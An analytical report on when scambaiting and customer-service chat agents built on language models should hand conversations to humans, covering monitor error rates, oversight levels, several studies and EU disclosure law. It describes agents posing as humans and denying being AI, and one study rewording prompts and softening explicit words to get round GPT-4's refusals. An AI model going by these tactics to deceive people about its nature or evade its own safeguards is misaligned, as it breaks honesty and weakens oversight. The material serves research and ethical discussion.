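# Human escalation for language-model chat agents: flagging replies that look artificial and handing the conversation to a person

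## What escalation to a person means, and where it is used

Human escalation means letting a language model hold a conversation on its own and calling in a person when the conversation goes wrong. The model, called a chat agent, works from instructions and often has a persona, an invented identity with a biography and habits that it has to keep up. Customer-service departments use human escalation, as do some scambaiters, who fight online fraud by posing as victims to waste scammers' time or to obtain information such as the bank accounts that receive the stolen money. Scambaiting is the best-documented case of an adversarial conversation, in which the other side has opposed aims and may test or deceive the agent, and a single odd reply can end the conversation.

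For *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, Bajaj and Edwards (2023) connected ChatGPT to a mail server that answered real fraudsters for four weeks. One of their two versions was instructed, "You are a person and not a language model." Yet when scammers asked the supposed victim for a WhatsApp contact, the model sometimes refused, saying "I am an AI language model and do not have a WhatsApp account." The system had no step for catching such a draft, so it was sent. Some scammers ended the exchange, while others carried on as if they hadn't noticed. One thought the sender was a human playing games, insisted that there was no such thing as an AI language model, and asked again for the personal details.

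Anyone reading that draft would have stopped it in a second or two. But automation is meant to spare people from reading every draft, so the system needs another way to select the ones a person sees.

### How a reply gets written and checked

A language model does not store a conversation by itself, so each time a message arrives, the surrounding software assembles a single text that normally contains the instructions, the persona and the conversation so far. The model then writes what comes next.

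The instructions tell the model how to behave. Bajaj and Edwards told one version to be dull, gullible and easy to persuade, and to keep asking follow-up questions. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 pose as a customer of illicit video-chat services on Telegram, and asked it for short, colloquial replies that moved towards a payment. The persona is usually a set of facts. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026), a study of fake job offers, includes one for a veterinarian in Columbus, Ohio, with an employer and a date of birth. Small omissions from the text can cause mistakes. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) had to add the persona's local time to every message in their system, CHATTERBOX, because in pilots the model said good morning in the evening.

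Bajaj and Edwards gave their model only the latest email in the thread, so it kept asking questions that the scammer had already answered. This partly helped, because it made the victim seem forgetful and kept the exchange going. But when one suspicious scammer asked for a copy of the first email, the model could not provide one, and this gave the model away.

The model's output is only a draft. A monitor, which can be software or a person, may check it before it leaves. After the check, there are four possibilities:

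1. The software sends the reply, often after a random delay, since an instant answer at any hour of the day would look odd.
2. The software discards the draft and asks for a new one. Yao and colleagues did this when GPT-4 refused to play along: they reworded the prompt slightly and tried up to three times. Bajaj and Edwards proposed something similar after their experiment, with the model drafting several replies and a selection step choosing the best.
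3. The software holds the draft until a person has looked at it.
4. A person takes control of the conversation and writes the messages from then on. This moment is the handover.

An escalation trigger is the condition that causes a hold or a handover. It can be as simple as the word "selfie" appearing in the incoming message, or it can depend on how a second model scores the draft after reading the whole conversation.

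How easily a reply can be held for review depends on the medium. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed an email deployment in which the fake victims took nearly eleven hours on average to answer a scammer, so another half hour for a reviewer would hardly be noticeable. A phone call has no such gap between replies. Handing the conversation to a person is harder than holding a reply in either medium, because the person has to learn the persona and then keep sounding like it.

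### Three reasons to call a person

One reason to escalate is that a reply looks artificial. It may be too stiff or too helpful, contradict the persona, or state outright that a machine wrote it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) explains why scammers have reason to look for such signs. A scammer who wrongly drops a real victim loses one possible payment, but one who trusts a baiter may reveal a bank account that defenders can report and shut down, and replacing it costs money. Scammers also tend to give account details late in the conversation, so the agent has to get through all the earlier screening before it obtains anything useful.

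Another reason to involve a person is that a reply can sound human and still do harm. The recipient might not be a scammer, or the model might invent personal details that happen to belong to a real person. For this kind of reason, Yao and colleagues read every message before it went out, and they accepted that this kept their study small.

A person may also be needed because the agent can't do the next step, even when nothing is wrong with its prose. In Pitumpe and Rahmati's system, a person has to enter website addresses and referral codes before the software can carry out the fake job's "tasks".

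This report focuses on artificial-looking replies, but real systems escalate for all three reasons, sometimes in one trigger. When a scammer asks CHATTERBOX for a selfie, a person must confirm before the system acts. Spokoyny and colleagues explain that the models' own tools for such actions proved unreliable and that sending pictures is risky enough to warrant a check. A clumsy answer would also be a fairly good sign to the scammer that the victim does not exist. Because these reasons overlap, published counts of how often people stepped in don't show how often the agent sounded like a machine. An operator who edits a draft may be fixing its tone, removing a risky detail, or just preferring a different sentence.

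### Full automation, message approval and selective escalation

Operators can choose among three levels of human involvement. With full automation, the agent sends its replies without a person checking them. With message approval, a person reads every draft before it is sent. With selective escalation, the agent sends replies automatically unless a trigger calls in a person.

Bajaj and Edwards used full automation in their experiment, at least for the individual emails. Western Amber, a more recent voice system built by the YouTuber Kitboga and his team, comes close to full automation. It telephones known scam centres and keeps several scammers talking at once with minimal human input, according to Fulcrum's *Using Large Language Models to Disrupt Scammers in Southeast Asia*. Yao and colleagues used message approval. CHATTERBOX and Anansi both use selective escalation.

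Researchers' labels for their own systems can be misleading. Siadati and colleagues compare an "LLM-only" mode with a human-in-the-loop mode, but a person reviewed every message in both. In the "LLM-only" mode, an operator had to check each message for safety before it was sent, but didn't edit it. The comparison therefore tests the effect of letting the operator change the wording.

Selective escalation becomes message approval if the trigger fires on every draft and full automation if it never fires, so it is not a fully separate category. Between those extremes, the results depend on how well the monitor tells bad drafts from good ones.

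### Counting a monitor's mistakes

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 replies, of which 50 are bad, meaning they would make an attentive reader suspect a machine.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable replies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad replies that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

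An 80% recall with a 10% false-alarm rate sounds respectable, yet seven in ten of the drafts that reach the reviewer are fine. This comes from the rarity of bad replies. If b is the share of drafts that are bad, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If the agent improves so that only 1% of its drafts are bad and the monitor stays the same, precision drops to about 7%, and the reviewer reads thirteen flagged drafts to find one that needs help. A published recall or false-alarm rate is therefore of little use for estimating a reviewer's workload unless the share of bad drafts is also reported.

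It also matters whether errors are counted per reply or per conversation. At the table's rates, and assuming errors fall independently, a conversation with twenty agent replies has about a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply if there is no monitor. With the monitor, and a reviewer who fixes whatever it flags, the chance that a bad reply slips through falls to about 18%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86%. If every flag led to a full handover, people would take over most conversations for no reason. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster (a scammer who wants a video call will ask again), but the overall pattern should hold.

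Escalation assumes that somebody knows which replies are bad, and with real adversaries that is often a guess. Of the 53 confirmed sellers in Yao and colleagues' study, 30 gave a payment method, 15 never answered, and the conversations with the other 8 broke off. The researchers suspect that those 8 had spotted a bot, though none of them said so. In contrast, Bajaj and Edwards saw scammers keep going after reading a plain admission that they were talking to a bot.

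### From recordings to language models

Automated scambaiting is older than the language models that now carry it out. The best-known early example is Lenny, a recorded voice that dates from 2009, according to *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll* (dmoberhaus). People transfer unwanted phone calls to Lenny, which answers in the voice of a vague, friendly old man. *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) reports that the system has no speech recognition and plays 16 recordings in a fixed order, each after the caller has been silent for 1.55 seconds. After the last recording, it returns to the fifth and continues indefinitely.

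Sahin and colleagues studied 200 of these calls. Callers stayed on the line for a little over ten minutes on average, and they said they were talking to a recording or an automated system in only 11 calls. The persona partly explains this. Lenny hesitates, repeats himself and mishears, and callers put this down to age; seven of them thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse.

The 5% figure makes him seem more convincing than he was. The server's owner chose which calls to publish, and a caller who worked it out and silently hung up would not count as having noticed. Among the scam callers, as opposed to telemarketers and fundraisers, 89% hung up without a proper goodbye.

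In November 2017, New Zealand's online safety organisation, Netsafe, launched Re:scam, to which anyone could forward a scam email (Netsafe, 2017). The program answered the scammer under one of several personas, with jokes and deliberate grammatical errors. Netsafe called it artificial intelligence, but Siadati and colleagues describe the original version as a set of fixed conversational templates. By late 2018 it had sent more than a million emails in 70,000 conversations, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Anti-scammer chat-bot takes out film festival's anti-fraud award* (2018).

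Lenny and Re:scam needed little monitoring because a person had written or recorded every line in advance. A line could turn up in the wrong place, but it could not contain a new kind of mistake, as a language model's reply can. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (Chen, Wang and Edwards, 2022) tested both human-written and generated replies on real scammers and found trade-offs between them. Bajaj and Edwards later noted that conversations in that study commonly ended when the model produced a poor piece of text. A year after the study, ChatGPT wrote far better emails, but it also told some scammers that it was an AI language model.

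Automated scambaiting now happens on a large scale. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, reports 2.5 million fake conversations, which works out at under four minutes each. Hobbyists have been slower to automate. Participants in *Beyond the Prank* (2026) mostly kept themselves in the loop and used models to make props, such as a fake speech for an 80th birthday.

### How customer service differs

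Most companies that hand conversations from software to people do it in customer service. Models that predict when a customer needs a person are one source of evidence on when to escalate. Customer service is a friendlier setting, though, because customers want the agent to succeed so that they get a refund or a working phone. They may also know from the start that the agent is a machine, and they can ask for a human.

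Customers do wonder whether they are chatting with a person or a bot. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, includes forum threads with titles like "Chat customer service: human or bot?" A customer who learns it is a bot may well carry on, since the refund is still available, but a scammer has no reason to stay.

The handover also works differently. A company can announce that a colleague is joining the chat, and the colleague can use their own name and ask the customer to explain the problem again. A scambaiter who takes over from an agent has to do it without the scammer noticing, while keeping to the life story the agent was using.

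## The case for letting the agent run alone

The main argument for full automation is volume. In *Puppeteer*, Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues accept that human scambaiters tend to be very successful, but argue that people can't keep up with the number of scams. They cite an industry group that counted over 1.3 million new attacks in late 2023. Having a person check replies also slows them down, and models may now sound human enough that the checking is mostly wasted effort. A smaller advantage is that scambaiters who never take over from the agent don't have to imitate it.

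### Volume and speed

The Australian company Apate relies heavily on automation. Its founder, Dali Kaafar, once kept a phone scammer talking for 44 minutes during a family picnic, and realised that the caller couldn't ring anyone else in the meantime. Apate's agents now keep scammers talking by phone, text message and email. They held the 2.5 million conversations mentioned earlier, and the telecoms provider TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to them, according to company figures reported by Lacsina. 杨 (2026), in *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报*, reports that the company has about 20 staff, so they can't be reading many of these conversations.

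Eyers (2026) reported in the Australian Financial Review that six workers, known as the Pollen team, manage the bots at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of Apate's clients. *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, a summary of the newspaper's reporting, gives their load as 2,249 simultaneous conversations on one Thursday afternoon, or about 375 per worker. Six people can hardly approve every message at that ratio. Overnight the bots produced 81 security alerts, which staff reviewed in business hours, but these may not concern the quality of the replies, since the team mainly looks for the accounts that scammers use. As far as the published reports show, the bots send their replies without human review, and staff supervise the system and act on the information it collects.

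In one of the bank's conversations, a scammer posing as Elon Musk tried to sell Tesla shares for bitcoin. The bot kept the conversation going for 258 messages over 48 hours, until the scammer gave it an Australian bank account that the bank could flag. The bank presumably picked a good example to show a journalist, but the scammer was real, and nothing in the story suggests that a person stepped in.

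The same conversation gives a rough estimate of the staff needed to approve messages. If half of the 258 messages came from the bot, it sent about 2.7 an hour. At that rate, 2,249 conversations would produce about 6,000 drafts an hour, and at ten seconds per draft, 17 people would have to read without a break. Covering nights and weekends would take more than 70 full-time staff. Most conversations are probably slower than this one, so the real number may be much lower. That would be expensive for a large bank, but possible.

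The argument from scale looks much stronger when the alternative is people who write everything themselves. The bank estimates that its bots handle 100 times what human operators used to. If that is right, the agent would need a disclosure rate (the share of conversations in which the scammer reveals the information sought) of only 1% to match the total from operators who got an account number out of every scammer. But a reviewer who only approves drafts gets through far more conversations than someone who writes them, so the agent's advantage over message approval is much smaller. The calculation also counts only successes, and handling 100 times the volume would multiply any harmful replies by 100 too.

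The volume has kept growing. Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* puts the total at more than 350,000 since the 2025 launch.

Speed matters most on the phone. Kaafar told Marketplace in *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025) that people expect an answer within about 300 milliseconds. Nobody can read and approve each reply that quickly during a call, although a person could still listen in and take over. This argument is weak for email, where hours between replies are normal.

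Apate's figures are weakest as evidence that its agents are convincing. When the interviewer asked Kaafar how often scammers realise that they are talking to a bot, he instead said how long conversations last, which is up to 50 minutes and very often 20 minutes or more. *Apate.ai*, a case study of the TPG pilot by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, gives a maximum of 54 minutes. Yet Apate's average conversation lasts under four minutes. Some of the short ones must be robocalls, which Kaafar says the agents also receive, and others may be brief text exchanges. It is not publicly known how many ended because the scammer recognised the bot.

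Apate's staff treat swearing as a sign of success, and Kaafar says their dashboard has a milestone for the ten millionth F-word. This isn't great evidence either, since a scammer may swear out of frustration with a slow victim or after realizing that the victim is software.

杨 reports that Commonwealth Bank's publicly reported scam losses fell by 76% with the help of Apate's intelligence. Banks change many defences at once, so it's hard to know how much of the fall is due to the bots. Even if all of it were, we couldn't tell from the figure whether the bots would have done better with a person checking them.

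### Keeping a model on track with software

According to Charnsethikul and colleagues, a language model that has to extract information tends either to drift from that goal or to pursue it so rigidly that it repeats itself and reveals that it is artificial. A human supervisor could correct both failures, but Puppeteer, their scambaiting system, uses software to do so.

A language-understanding component first checks whether each incoming message contains the information sought, which is easy for something with a fixed format, like a phone number. If it doesn't, ChatGPT estimates how well the message fits each of five kinds of pushback: the scammer asks for something, offers help, raises a problem, refuses, or says something unrelated.

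The estimates then go to a state machine, which is a list of situations with rules for moving between them. The researchers call it an agenda and use one for the scammer's address and another for the phone number. Each agenda starts with a request, ends when the full answer has arrived, and has states in between for a partial answer and for each kind of pushback. The current state determines which instruction the language model receives, such as to ask for the rest of an address or to seek another solution after a refusal. The model, again ChatGPT, then writes a one-sentence reply.

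An agenda doesn't discard its old view of the conversation with every message. It blends the two. If P(s) is the old probability of pushback type s, I(s) the new estimate for it, and m the largest of the new estimates, then

new P(s) = [(1 − m) · P(s) + m · I(s)] / (the sum of the same expression over all five types).

In the researchers' example, the agent has asked for a phone number and the scammer suggests that the victim give theirs instead. The old probability of "asks for something" was 0.19, and the new estimate is 0.88, which is also the value of m. The numerator is 0.12 × 0.19 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.80. Dividing by the sum for all five types, about 1.18, gives 0.67, so the agenda now treats the message as a request. A vaguer message would have a lower m, which would give the old probabilities more weight.

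Other rules limit how pushy the agent gets. It may ask for information at most twice in a row before it has to socialise for a turn, unless it has just made progress. After 12 turns without progress, it shares a detail from its fake profile in the hope of getting something back, and if that doesn't work, it just chats until the scammer leaves. Twelve turns without progress would be a sensible point to hand the conversation to a person, but the agent only changes tactics.

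To test this, the researchers paid volunteers to play the scammer. Some claimed to be from Amazon customer service, and others offered a gift card from an invented company. The victim was either Puppeteer or plain GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) with a fixed prompt. The researchers didn't tell participants beforehand that the victim was a bot, and asked them at the end whether it had been human. Each column of the table covers 22 participants.

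| | GPT-3.5, Amazon | Puppeteer, Amazon | GPT-3.5, gift card | Puppeteer, gift card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the victim was human | 12 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Gave at least part of an address | 12 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Gave a complete address | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Gave a phone number | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Average length in turns | 13.2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 13.5 |

In the best-known result, over 72% of participants in the Amazon scenario took Puppeteer for a human. In the gift card scenario, 64% did. The 68% who gave up information gave a full or partial address. The plain model got one more phone number than Puppeteer in the Amazon scenario, so Charnsethikul and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that Puppeteer beats it on every measure. The two systems also obtained the same number of complete addresses, so Puppeteer's lead in addresses consists entirely of partial ones, such as a city and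 a state. These can still help link scams to each other, but they aren't enough to locate a scammer's office.

The numbers are also small, so the researchers ran no significance tests. A difference of sixteen people to twelve could easily be luck. The two scenarios combined give 30 of 44 for Puppeteer and 20 of 44 for the plain model, which is more convincing but still borderline.

The bigger problem is that the scammers were study participants recruited through Prolific and paid $3. A researcher watched each chat and reminded them to follow the instructions. They gave away an address the researchers had made up, so they risked nothing by trusting the victim. A real scammer risks losing a bank account and has probably met scambaiters before. Even among these amateurs, 6 of 22 in one scenario and 8 of 22 in the other decided that Puppeteer was a bot. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, and a current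 model would surely do better with the same participants, but that wouldn't show how it would do with professionals.

### A week with a model and a person

Newer models have been tested for longer, but in the scammer's role. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied whether gangs could automate romance-baiting, in which scammers build an emotional relationship over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Their agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

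The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training and the other was the agent, but participants believed that both were people. The two partners worked from similar instructions. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

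Participants trusted the model more than the human partner overall, with a p-value of 0.007. This means that a gap at least this large would turn up in fewer than one in a hundred such studies if people trusted both partners equally. The difference came mostly from emotional trust and a sense of connection. The model also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but not by a statistically significant margin. With the app, 46% did what the model asked, compared with 18% who did what the human asked.

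In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four. The two partners also used different pretexts and recommended different apps, the model a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. Some people may just have preferred the productivity app, so the trust scores seem like the better evidence.

In the study, the agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time. When it blamed forgetfulness, participants readily accepted the excuse. One participant found the agent's replies suspiciously nice and caring, and asked if they were written with AI. The agent said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. If people forgive errors this easily, many of the replies a monitor would hold don't need to be held.

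Models may also be less likely now to say outright that they are AIs, a problem Bajaj and Edwards struggled with. Gressel and colleagues told three commercial models to stay in character, then asked each one five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. No model admitted it in any of the 300 attempts. But they asked in plain words and in fresh sessions, and people who want to unmask an agent have craftier tests.

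The result least favorable to full automation came after the week ended, when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI. Of the 22 participants, 20 picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues think that once people knew, they reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. That's plausible, but the oddities must have been there in the first place. A scammer who knows about AI scambaiters is in the same position as these participants after the reveal. However, choosing between two partners when exactly one is a machine is easier than judging a single chat, so the result probably exaggerates how often a wary scammer would be right.

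The study raises the possibility that a handover might make the conversation worse, if a trained person earns less trust than the model over a week. The study didn't test handovers, though, and its human partners had neither the experience nor the motives of a professional. The agent also wasn't left entirely alone, because software scanned the messages for signs of distress and a member of staff read the chats twice a day to keep participants safe.

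Scam gangs use people for the final stage of a scam. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work there. About 87% of the staff do the early chatting, and once a victim trusts them, they pass the conversation to a senior specialist who gets the money. The insiders consistently described this last stage as too important to automate, because it takes improvisation and a good sense of the victim's mood. The equivalent in scambaiting would be the moment when a scammer is about to reveal an account. The gangs have every reason to save on labour, so their use of specialists here supports having people available. Their use of people for the earlier stages is weaker evidence, because insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

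### Thresholds in place of a reviewer

Puppeteer keeps an agent focused, but a human reviewer also stops replies that could do harm. In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues try to automate this safety check. Three thresholds control their system, which is meant for ordinary users of messaging apps. It watches a chat, estimates how likely it is to be a scam, and can take over from the user to keep the scammer busy.

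The first applies to the running scam score. When the score passes it, the system warns the user and, if the user agrees, starts to answer in the user's place. A second, lower threshold applies to the same score once the agent is talking. If the score falls below it, or climbs past the first threshold again, the system asks the user whether to continue, stop or report the other party. The last threshold applies to each draft. The model writes several candidate replies (five in the tests), and each gets an engagement score E, for how likely the scammer is to keep talking, and a harm score H, for the risk that the reply reveals personal information or endangers the user. Both run from 0 to 1. The system discards any draft whose H is over the limit and ranks the others by

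f = α · log(1 + E) − γ · H²,

where α and γ set how much engagement and safety count. The logarithm means that extra engagement matters less and less, while squaring H makes the penalty grow faster as the risk rises.

This example uses invented scores, sets both weights to 1, and applies a harm limit of 0.4, which the researchers used in one of their evaluations. A lively draft with E = 0.9 and H = 0.35 gets about 0.52. A slightly duller one with E = 0.8 and H = 0.1 gets about 0.58, so the system sends it. The system rejects a third draft with H = 0.5, however engaging, because it exceeds the harm limit.

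The thresholds replace the person who reads each reply, but the user still has to agree at the start and decide at the turning points. In the researchers' tests, MD-Judge, their best fine-tuned language model overall at detecting scams, wrongly flagged between 0% and 32% of legitimate conversations, depending on the data set. Without the user's consent, the agent would sometimes stall a legitimate contact, such as a delivery driver.

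Three raters judged replies from 100 conversations without knowing which of two models had written them. MD-Judge scored 4.3 out of 5 for realism, against 3.9 for the other model, and the raters considered 96% of its replies safe, against 92%. These scores are decent, but 4% unsafe replies is a lot for a system with no reviewer. If unsafe replies occurred independently, about a third of conversations with ten agent replies would contain at least one. The raters compared two automated systems, so the result can't show how either would do against a human reviewer.

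A score for each message can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Gressel and colleagues ran standard content filters on synthetic scam conversations. One filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of the tax scams but none of the romance-baiting, because each message was friendly on its own. Hossain and colleagues retrained their versions of such filters, which may help. Their scam score covers the whole conversation, but their harm limit applies to one draft at a time.

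The main limit of their evaluation is that no scammer ever answered the agent. The researchers had the model write new replies to messages in recorded and synthetic conversations. The next message came regardless of what the agent wrote, so a reply that would have made a real scammer stop replying did not end the conversation. The engagement score is a prediction, and the researchers drew its training data from general chat collections, where people have little reason to test whether the other side is a machine. The formula has no separate term for how artificial a reply looks. A stiff, obviously machine-written draft that reveals nothing private gets a good harm score, and only the engagement score could keep it from being sent.

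## The case for a person approving every message

The main argument for having a person approve every message is about responsibility, so approval could be worthwhile even if the agent always sounded human. The agent deceives whoever it talks to, that person may be innocent or acting under threat, and nobody can take back a message once the other side has read it. A person who approves each message can answer for the decision to send it, which software that scores drafts for harm cannot do.

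### Who might be on the other side

Someone who mistypes a phone number might reach CHATTERBOX and take it for a friendly stranger. Spokoyny and colleagues expect this to be rare but take several precautions. CHATTERBOX never makes the first contact and never writes again to someone who has stopped answering, and a person approves the first ten interactions with each new party. Human scambaiters have not always been as careful. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Ethical Scam Baiting as an Intelligence Tool* notes that some scambaiting has involved innocent third parties. Most of the larger communities wrote ethical rules for their members, but other groups had no restrictions.

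The other person may also be someone forced to scam. At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026), and many were trafficked. A survivor from Sri Lanka described hours of immersion in a "water prison" for missing monthly targets. A Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. An agent that wastes such a worker's time could get them punished.

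Message approval helps only a little when scammers are coerced. A reviewer could remove a taunt, or notice a plea for help before the agent answers it with small talk. But the harm comes from the hours the scammer loses, and every message sent in those hours may be harmless. A reviewer also can't usually tell from a chat whether a scammer is working willingly. Coercion is therefore mainly an argument against wasting scammers' time for its own sake, whoever writes the messages. It is a weaker argument against an agent that gets a bank account number quickly and then stops.

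### LURE, a study with a reviewer throughout

Yao and colleagues had a person approve each message in LURE, the system in which GPT-4 posed as a customer for illicit video chats. LURE searched Telegram for groups that advertised paid sexual chats, and a language model judged which ones were relevant, leaving doubtful cases to a person. In 98 groups and channels, the researchers found 120 suspected sellers and confirmed 53 of them.

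Each conversation opened with a stock question, such as "Hi, how much do your services cost?" GPT-4 took over only if the seller answered. The software replaced explicit words with milder ones to make GPT-4 less likely to refuse. It also extracted text from images, because many sellers sent payment details as pictures. A conversation ended when the seller gave a payment method or stopped answering, or when GPT-4 refused three times in a row. The researchers also ended a conversation if the seller seemed unwilling or uncomfortable.

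The reviewers looked for harm, such as insults or sensitive information, more than for signs of a machine. They had good reason to be careful, because they say this trade is in a "legal gray area" in many countries. They call the sellers cybercriminals, but they never bought anything, so they couldn't tell which sellers would have delivered what they advertised. Some of the 53 may just have been sex workers looking for customers.

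| Outcome | Sellers | Share of all 53 | Share of the 38 who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a payment method | 30 | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| Broke off | 8 | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| Never replied | 15 | 28.3% | – |

Yao and colleagues present the 56.6% as the share of conversations that GPT-4 kept going without the seller noticing a bot. The 78.9% among the 38 sellers who replied is a fairer measure of the model, because the other 15 saw only the stock question. The sample is small, so the 78.9% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 89%.

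Neither percentage directly measures whether the sellers believed that the customer was human. None of the 8 who broke off said they had spotted a bot, and the researchers acknowledge that network trouble or something else may have been the cause. The 30 "successes" don't show this either, because a seller who sends payment details to everyone who asks has little reason to care whether a customer is real. One seller used a labelled Telegram bot to explain how to order, after which the messages read as if a person, or possibly another language model, had taken over. The conversations were also short, with a median of three rounds, so GPT-4 had few chances to make a mistake.

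The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The researchers analyse prices from 41 conversations, three more than the number of confirmed sellers who replied. Some of the 67 unconfirmed accounts probably replied too, but the results don't show what happened to them.

Even with perfect counts, LURE couldn't show how GPT-4 would have done without a reviewer, because Yao and colleagues don't report how many drafts they stopped or changed. If they stopped and changed none, 78.9% is also the result for GPT-4 alone. But if one draft in ten would have ended the conversation and the reviewers caught all of these, about 27% of conversations with three replies would have contained such a draft. Without the reviewers, about 8 of the 30 successes would then have failed, and the rate would have been about 58%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but reviewers checking for insults would surely also stop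 a draft in which GPT-4 announced that it was an AI. Recording which drafts the reviewers sent, edited or rejected would have taken little effort and shown how much they affected the result.

### Deception without consent

Researchers who study people normally need their informed consent, but a scammer who knows about the study won't behave as usual. University ethics boards can waive the requirement, and Pitumpe and Rahmati got a waiver for Anansi because the risk was minimal and telling scammers in advance would have made the research impractical. They argue that scammers see only the kind of victim behaviour they would meet in their work anyway.

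Spokoyny and colleagues, who also got a waiver, admit deceiving people who never agreed to take part. They think the public interest outweighs this, because scams do great damage and understanding them should help to protect victims. They also point out that the scammers choose to make contact, and that the study shouldn't harm them because the researchers don't try to identify anyone. LURE's first messages went to people who had not written to the researchers, and I find no comparable defence of this, although an ethics board approved that study and a law professor advised on it.

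The board that approved Spokoyny and colleagues' study judged the risk to be minimal "given the protocol design and the controls in place", and human approval of every message was one of those controls. Anyone who copies the agent without the human reviewer can't rely on the board's judgement. This may be part of why academic scambaiting systems so often include a person, while companies and hobbyists, who don't usually answer to such a board, are freer to automate.

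The volunteers in the romance-baiting experiment had much more protection than scammers get. Gressel and colleagues obtained their consent to a study that would withhold some information from them, and monitored them for distress.

Reading every message doesn't make a deception acceptable. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich were criticized for posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask for arguments against their own opinions. The researchers checked each comment for harm before posting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). But their accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics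 I've ever seen."

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* adds that the university's ethics committee had warned them that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding.

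A comment can pass a check for harmful content and still be part of an unacceptable deception. People objected to the fake identities and lack of consent in the Zurich study, and a reviewer can't fix either by improving the wording. Scambaiters have a much better excuse than the researchers, because a scammer is trying to rob the person they think they are talking to. But that excuse fails if the other person isn't a scammer, so a reviewer has to check who the other person is as well as what the draft says.

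### The European duty to disclose an AI

Deceiving people about whether they are talking to an AI is also a legal problem in the European Union. Under the current wording of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply where it is obvious.

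This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A grace period until 2 December covered only a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

In its July guidelines on the Article, the European Commission (2026) adds that a system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks. A scambaiting agent that followed these rules would have to introduce itself as an AI and admit it again when the scammer got suspicious, which would defeat its purpose. The guidelines will apply only once they are formally adopted, after all the translations are ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026), but the duty in the Article itself doesn't depend on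 them.

Operators may be able to avoid the disclosure duty by having a person approve every message, because the duty covers only direct interaction with an AI. The guidelines exempt AI outputs that have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". Their examples of indirect interaction include customer-service staff who use an AI tool to help them communicate. Replies that an agent sends automatically under selective escalation would still need disclosure, because it isn't enough that a person could step in. This gives European operators a reason to approve every message even if the drafts are excellent.

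It's less clear that a scambaiter counts as the main interlocutor when they click "send" on drafts an agent has written in the voice of an invented person. The scambaiter also has to review the drafts properly. Under a different rule, on published text, the European Commission doesn't count superficial checks such as spell-checking as human review. A regulator might well take a similar view of someone who approves drafts after a glance.

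#### The exception for investigating crime

The Article exempts AI systems that are "authorised by law" to detect, prevent or prosecute crime, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. The guidelines give an undercover police agent as an example.

Private scambaiters are in a weaker position. In a May draft of the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) wrote that the exception could cover "private actors, such as security companies or financial institutions", if the law authorised them. The July text mentions only public authorities. The Article itself has no such limit, so a court might still accept a bank that a national law had authorised to run scambaiting agents. Without such a law, a private scambaiter wouldn't have qualified even under the May draft. The law has to specify the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use, so scambaiting doesn't qualify just because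 it is legal or helps the police.

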